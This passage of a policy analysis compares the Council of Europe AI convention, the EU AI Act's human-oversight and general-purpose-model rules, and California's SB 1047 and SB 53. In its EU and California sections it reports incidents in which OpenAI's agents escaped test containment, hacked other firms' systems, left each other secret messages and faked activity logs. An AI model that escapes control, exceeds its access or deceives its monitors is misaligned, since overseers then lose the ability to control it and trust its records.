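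The convention does not cover national defence. States are also not required to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, but those activities must still comply with international law. Ordinary police work is covered, as are systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. The reach of the security exemption will depend largely on what governments call national security, since the convention gives no international body the power to overrule them.

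The convention also exempts research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of a frontier laboratory's internal work is therefore exempt. The convention might still cover the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, for example if the agents reached people's private data, but that is open to legal argument.

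### The same software in a ministry and an insurance company

Suppose a program scores disability claims for signs of fraud and recommends stopping payment when the score is high. A ministry uses it for state benefits, and an insurer uses it for private policies. A woman with a damaged spine receives money from both, and both stop paying her on the same day.

The convention fully covers the ministry's use of the program if her country has ratified it. The government must have measures in place to assess the risk to claimants and to keep watching for errors. The woman must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and to complain to an authority, and according to the commentary, a person should review her case. The government could argue that stopping her benefit does not significantly affect her rights, but that would be hard to defend.

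Her protection when dealing with the insurer depends on the country's declaration. In Norway she would have the same protection as with the ministry, because Norway has promised to apply the duties to companies. In Ukraine the convention itself would not give her that protection. The government would have to address the risk, but it could do so through an insurance law or a code of conduct that insurers write for themselves. She might learn from the ministry why the program flagged her but nothing from the insurer, even though both used the same program and got the same score. Other national laws might still help her.

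Which of the convention's rules apply depends on the task, not the type of organisation. If a ministry paid an insurer to process state benefit claims, the public-sector rules would cover that part of the insurer's work. If a security service ran an AI program on the same claims to look for terrorist financing, the state could exempt that use from the convention.

### Who wanted the choice on companies

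The Council of Europe began work on the convention in 2019, and a committee of its member states started drafting it in 2022. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study by the think tank GPPi, found that the Commission and the United States dominated the discussions.

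Campaign groups had less access. The Council of Europe says 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part. But Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites Euractiv reporting that the US government had proposed keeping such groups out of the drafting. The CAIDP, an AI policy campaign group that took part throughout, complained that non-member states had excluded such groups and made the negotiations secretive.

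By June 2023, the United States was leading a push to exclude private companies from the treaty. Euractiv's report, *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, warned that this might make the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), the European Commission wanted the convention to cover the public and private sectors by default, while the United States wanted it to cover companies only if their own government opted in.

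The talks stalled in January 2024. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain sided with the United States, and the group threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* notes that the treaty would have had less weight without their signatures, and the United States is home to the leading AI companies.

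Campaigners tried to stop the private sector exemption. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for security and defence. Canadian experts and organisations argued that the same rules should apply to everyone, in a letter described in CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*.

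The final clause is a compromise, closer to what the Americans wanted. The EU secured a duty to address private-sector risks, with no opt-out, but states can meet that duty without applying the convention's rules to companies, which was the Americans' main aim. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. It now looks unlikely to ratify, because President Trump has rejected international governance of AI, so the Europeans may have weakened the clause to win over a country that will never be bound by the convention. The concession may still prove useful, because Britain, Israel, Canada and Japan have also signed, and any of them could ratify without the United States.

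### Four ratifications short

The Dutch Treaty Database had these entries on 23 October 2026:

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | none |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | none |
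| International organisation (1) | European Union | 15 May 2026 |

Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately.

The EU ratified the convention twenty months after signing it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025 (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265*, 2025). The European Parliament then consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

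At least three of the five ratifications must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more are needed, at least three of them from members. Unless an EU country signs on its own or another European state joins, those three must come from the fifteen in the table. The fourth could come from any signatory, including Canada or Japan.

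Three months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the three months would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, the day after the list's date, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

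The agreement establishing China's World AI Cooperation Organization needs at most one more ratification, so it may well enter into force before the Council of Europe convention, which opened for signature almost two years earlier.

### Can general wording gain force later?

An obvious criticism of the convention is that its text is too general to enforce. The drafters partly accept this, since their explanatory report describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality". If a ministry used a program to stop people's benefits and had an official check one in fifty of those decisions, nobody could tell from Article 8 alone whether this oversight was "adequate". A government that wanted to spend less could check only one in five hundred.

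The convention also sets no fine for a breach. States must settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and individuals get no new international court to complain to. In a member state, the woman with the stopped benefit could eventually apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but her case would rest on the older European Convention on Human Rights. The drafters did not intend the AI convention to create any new human rights.

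Defenders can reply that a framework treaty is supposed to start this way. Governments first agree on principles, then meet regularly and add precise rules in protocols, which are treaties attached to the first. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, but two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which included a timetable for cuts. The AI convention's preamble explicitly allows for further instruments.

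The convention also creates a Conference of the Parties, in which the states that have ratified would discuss problems, receive each other's reports and recommend how to interpret the text. The recommendations would not be binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had called for a treaty addressed to everyone involved in AI, but it welcomed this one. PACE expects interpretation to strengthen the convention over time, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, and it urged member states to apply the convention fully to private companies.

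The ozone treaty is an encouraging precedent, but governments can measure chemicals in tonnes and have no comparable unit for adequate oversight of AI. The Council of Europe's own data protection convention is perhaps a closer precedent. It opened for signature in 1981, entered into force in 1985 and became influential, but the protocol to modernise it came only in 2018, 37 years after the convention opened. AI developers will not pause their work for that long while a treaty is updated.

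The convention is also hard to change quickly, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government can block it. A protocol avoids that veto by binding only the states that ratify it, but these may not include the states that most need it. Any state can leave the convention with three months' notice, while members of China's organisation must give a year's notice.

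None of this can start before the convention enters into force. If that happened on 1 April 2027, the Conference would have until April 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, and the first national reports would be due by April 2029.

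## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The Council of Europe's convention leaves each state to decide what "adequate" oversight means. The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which is more precise. Article 14 of the Act lists what the people who oversee an AI system must be able to do, including stopping it. In July 2026, six days before Article 14 was due to take effect, the EU postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

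Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate chapter. That chapter already applies, and the European Commission may soon use it against OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or its purpose may fall within one of eight areas. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring counts as an essential service, so the clerk who signed the loan refusals would be an overseer under Article 14.

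A tool in one of these areas can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, lists software that schedules job interviews as exempt. Software that ranks the candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they rely mainly on its scores. The Commission's draft guidelines follow the same approach, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. A company therefore can't avoid the Act just by declaring that its software only makes recommendations. High-risk software also gets no general exemption for being free and open-source, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026).

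### What Article 14 requires

Most of the European Commission's *Article 14* applies to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, tell the customer which measures to take, or both. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger measures.

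The provider must enable the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

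These requirements cover much of the strict definition of control by Rosenbacke and colleagues, but they give the overseer no personal stake in speaking up. The second item is the weakest because it only requires awareness of automation bias, and an overseer who knows about the bias can still give in to it when tired.

The Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

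If each checker misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same one only once in a hundred. But two officers who look at the same blurred picture, with the same high score beside it, will tend to make the same mistake, so the gain from a second check is probably much smaller. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

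### What Article 26 asks of the user

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, and employers must inform staff before using one at work.

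"Support" could be read to include enough time, but the same article sets no minimum time per case and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A bank that gives its clerk 200 files a day might have to defend that choice, but would not be breaking an explicit rule. Banks can also meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

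A logistics company that receives 900 applications for 12 depot manager jobs might buy a tool that scores each CV and shows the recruiter the top 30.

The software firm trained the tool on data about people its customers had hired before, most of whom had unbroken careers. So the tool marks down people with career gaps, including many women who took time off to raise children. The Act has other rules on training data and accuracy that should catch this. If they fail, human oversight is the next defence.

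The firm adds an override button and a stop button, the easiest parts of Article 14 to satisfy. But the recruiter's screen shows 30 names, and the applicants disadvantaged by the system's bias are among the other 870. The recruiter could move any of them up the list, but has no reason to open the file of the applicant ranked 412th. No outside body has to inspect this design before the firm sells it. Of the eight areas, only biometrics currently involves such bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Article 14.

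In its instructions, the firm writes, "A trained recruiter should review the ranking." It could have told employers to read 40 rejected applications chosen at random and compare the share of women among the applicants with the share on the shortlist. At ten minutes each, the 40 files would take less than seven hours. The omission matters because Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the instructions are weak, the monitoring will be too, even though both companies can say they complied.

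The employer then assigns an experienced recruiter, who attends a half-day course and has the authority to reject the whole ranking. Her manager wants the interviews booked by Friday. She could reject the ranking, but she would have to explain the delay, and she has no evidence that anything is wrong.

She interviews the people on the list, finds most of them good and fills the posts. Every successful hire makes the tool look more reliable, since nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done. The duty to suspend the tool starts only when the company has reason to suspect a risk. The logs might reveal the pattern, but somebody would have to look for it before the company deletes them.

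### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a "fair" AI, designed not to discriminate, or a generic AI that discriminated. The researchers also compared these decisions with ones people made without AI, then held interviews and workshops.

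Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and that human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality, so the limited improvement came from the fairer system rather than from human oversight.

An early account of the study by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the team behind it, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and that participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The study therefore does not prove that people obey machines, since they can take little notice of advice and still treat good and bad advice alike. Overseers probably failed to distinguish the two because discrimination seldom shows in a single case. A fair tool and an unfair one may both recommend the same candidate,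 and the difference appears only across hundreds of decisions, which the person judging one file never sees together. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on the strength of automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not replicate that result. The officials may have been more careful because it took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch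 authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm on childcare benefits.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, which supports the Act's demand for competent overseers, but even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

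All of these were experiments. A recruiter whose own job depends on the outcome might take more care than the participants did, or less if she has a deadline and a few hundred files left to review.

### The argument that oversight makes things worse

Ben Green (2021), who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that the policies do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, but having a human involved reassures everyone, so agencies adopt flawed tools they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. Green has since pointed to overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

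Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

One reply is that removing people would be worse. The Berlin research institute HIIG studied lending and found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. This is compatible with much of what Green says, because the evidence against oversight mostly concerns routine work, such as a clerk signing 200 easy applications, rather than a loan officer spending an hour on a difficult one.

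Defenders of the Act can also argue that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 especially targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* from the Future of Life Institute (Uuk, 2026).

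That assessment only loosely resembles Green's first stage. The deployer must describe its oversight measures but does not have to prove that they work. Private employers are mostly exempt, and no public vote or hearing follows.

Regulators could close part of this gap without changing the law by deciding how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The ranking tool would pass a checklist, since it has a stop button and a trained recruiter. An experiment would put a few hundred applications through it, including some that it had wrongly marked down, and count how many of those errors the recruiter corrected. Green's objection has much less force against a system that has passed such an experiment. The drawbacks are the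 cost and the risk that a result from one employer will not hold at another with half the staff.

### Separate rules for the most capable models

Article 14 would not have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests, because a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system. The Act deals with such models separately and classes the most capable ones as models "with systemic risk", meaning that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

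The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on, for example, its capabilities or number of users, and can adjust the threshold without a new law. The Act therefore depends less on one number than it appears to. Its threshold is also lower than California's, so Anthropic's 2026 models that fall below California's may well exceed the European one.

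Providers of these models have four main duties. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send a first report. That deadline would have been hard for OpenAI's engineers to meet, though the five days arguably start only when a developer understands what has happened.

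According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires each provider to decide who inside the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who independently checks that it was done properly. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is closer than anything in Article 14 to what Rosenbacke and colleagues call institutional control. However, signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

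A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group but has not been placed there. The alert must state the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model itself and order changes. The panel cannot order anything, and the Commission can decide not to act on its experts' written warning.

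The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had criticised the Paris summit for sidelining safety. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

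### The first enforcement test

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations into agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

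It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Commission can reply that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk lasts through the model's whole life, which must include training and testing. If the companies successfully claimed the exemption, the power of recall would be of little use in a case like this, since an unreleased model cannot be recalled.

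Enforcement also depends on what companies choose to disclose. In an open letter signed by Stuart Russell and others, three advocacy groups complain that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance about how much computation a company used. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission also faced criticism within the EU in October over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

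### Why the high-risk duties are late

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The change delayed the duties for the eight listed areas by 16 months and those for products by 12. Most of the Act's other dates, listed by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, stayed the same.

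| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and general provisions; original date for the eight listed areas |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the eight listed areas, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |
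| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The main reason for the delay was that the EU was not ready. The European Commission (2025) pointed out that there were no harmonised standards for high-risk systems and that member states were late in appointing authorities. Article 14 requires these systems to be "effectively overseen", but without a standard a software firm cannot know whether its override button is enough, and it might pay for a design that a later standard rejects. Nobody would have been able to enforce the rule against a competitor that ignored it, either, if no authority had been appointed.

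The first argument against the delay is that applicants, whom the duties were supposed to protect, will wait another 16 months for safeguards that legislators had already agreed, even though employers and banks are using these tools now. Civil society groups raised concerns during the negotiations, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. The delay also rewards governments for missing their own deadlines. Some parts of Articles 14 and 26 hardly need a technical standard. An employer can give a recruiter the authority to reject a ranking, and tell applicants that software scored them, without waiting for one.

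The legislators postponed the whole set of duties, though a shorter delay for those simpler ones would have been a reasonable compromise. The same law also weakened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Companies must now support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The separate requirement to train overseers remains.

The European Parliament and Council also clarified an exemption that could outlast the delay. A provider that lawfully puts a single unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, until it significantly changes the design. The software firm in the example could sell its first copy on 1 December 2027 and then offer the same tool to private employers for years without having to comply with Article 14.

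## California's route from a vetoed bill to an expert report to a law

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, while the EU was still deciding how long to delay its human oversight requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's two strictest duties, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

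### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the means to shut the model down completely. The shutdown requirement would have applied only to models that companies directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It therefore would not have covered copies that others had downloaded.

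Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Wiener then amended it on industry advice, removing a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante's legal note for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The amended bill gave the division's role to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, to be appointed by the governor and legislature, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved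 it again by 30 to 9.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill picked out dangerous models by size and cost. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a recipe assistant and a program that helps run a power grid would have faced the same standards if both ran on the same large model. The governor wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory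 analysis", meaning evidence of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing.

Newsom's veto message did not object to the shutdown duty, the yearly audit or the penalties. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". His complaint about size was reasonable, but it was a reason to cover more models. SB 53 uses the same threshold, 10^26 operations, and requires much less of developers.

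### The academics and their report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules. Three academics led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto. Nearly all the other contributors came from the same three institutions. The group published a draft in March 2025, and its two dozen named reviewers included Bengio.

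Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any bill but offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify": the state should draw on what companies know about their own models, since they know the most, but someone else should be able to check what the companies report.

One principle Bommasani and colleagues argued for is that legislators should treat forecasts, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. No AI system had yet caused a catastrophe, and a legislature that accepts only observed harm as evidence can't act before the first one.

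The report also recommended that developers tell the public how they obtain training data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. Outside evaluators should have a safe harbour, a legal protection against being sued for their testing. Employees who report dangers should be protected, and the state should collect reports of harm from models in use. Thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary", so officials should be able to change the number or replace the measure.

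### What became law

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. Three weeks after the report came out, he expanded it to require transparency from the largest developers and credited the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The table compares the vetoed bill, the report's principles and the act as passed.

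| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Expert report (2025) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developer tests before release; outsider audits every year | Outside evaluation, with a safe harbour for evaluators | Developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | Not among the eight principles | No duty |
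| Safety frameworks | Publish, with redactions | Publish safety and security practices | Publish, comply, and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Set up a reporting system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Clear protection | Protection for employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
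| Liability | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not among the eight principles | No duty to make the model itself safe |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Not among the eight principles | $1 million per violation |

The recommendations on public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection all became law in some form, but the one on outside evaluation mostly did not. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could involve hardly any use of them. The act gives evaluators no safe harbour. It also does not require disclosure about training data, though an earlier California law already required it.

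The legislature's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of the act, show the same omission. Several repeat the report's principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named three key instruments for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and information sharing with the public. The act's version leaves out third-party evaluations: "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments".

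The San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reported that an earlier draft had required third-party audits. A later article for the same outlet, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four changes that legislators made to answer opponents, none of which follows from the expert report: they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, narrowed the definition of an incident, and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential.

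The bill also lost a provision that would have made its compute threshold easier to update. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the July 2025 draft allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. This was close to the adaptable threshold the experts had asked for. Under the final act, the Department of Technology may only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

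The penalty is small for the companies that face it. Only a "large frontier developer", with yearly revenue above $500 million, can be fined, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The EU's 3% limit for general-purpose models would allow a fine of $15 million against a company with $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

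### How the compute threshold works

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

A common estimate of the computation in the first run is six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) operations, or 7.2 × 10^25. Its developer might then train it further:

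| Stage | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Update six months later, to improve its coding | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

Only the update is a frontier model, so the developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases the update but not the first version, although the two may be almost equally capable. If the developer trained a new model from scratch instead, the count would start again at zero.

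Developers often use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one. The definition does not specify whether the large model's computation counts towards the smaller one's total. That computation probably doesn't count, since the act lists only the training of the model itself and of the model it was developed from.

Most Claude models released in 2026 fall outside this definition, because the figure Kaplan disclosed already includes later training. In many cases the total was considerably lower, as backslashN notes.

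Anthropic is probably still covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun training, one model above the threshold, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the exceptions include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. But several of the act's duties apply only to models above the threshold. If a Claude model below it caused a serious incident, the act would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it.

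The whistleblower rules are wider and cover dangers from any foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose model, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. So an employee who manages these risks could warn the Attorney General about a smaller Claude model, even if Anthropic had no duty to report the problem to the state.

Newsom's warning about smaller models now looks right, and it also applies to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would have had the same problem, though its Board of Frontier Models could have approved new regulations without another vote in the legislature. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability threshold would make it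 hard for a company to know before training. Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 would be easier, and the revenue limit would still exempt small companies from most of the requirements.

### The first year

The most visible result is the safety frameworks, which large developers must now follow, but the rest is mostly out of public view. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. The first anonymised figures on incidents are due from January 2027.

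No fines under the act are publicly known. State lawmakers said in September 2026 that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

In the first hard case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho reported that the state concluded the incident did not meet the act's threshold for reporting. The act recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or stealing a model's weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of damage, and nobody has reported such harm.

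The fourth kind of incident, which comes closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. According to Mission Local, evaluators at METR found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company or an official could easily decide that it did not. The definition is also flawed because the first three kinds of incident require harm to have occurred, while the purpose of reporting is to learn from failures that did not kill anyone.

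Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The claim is plausible, though he wrote the bill and has an interest in thinking so. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that increased the risk of critical harm, and its examples included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

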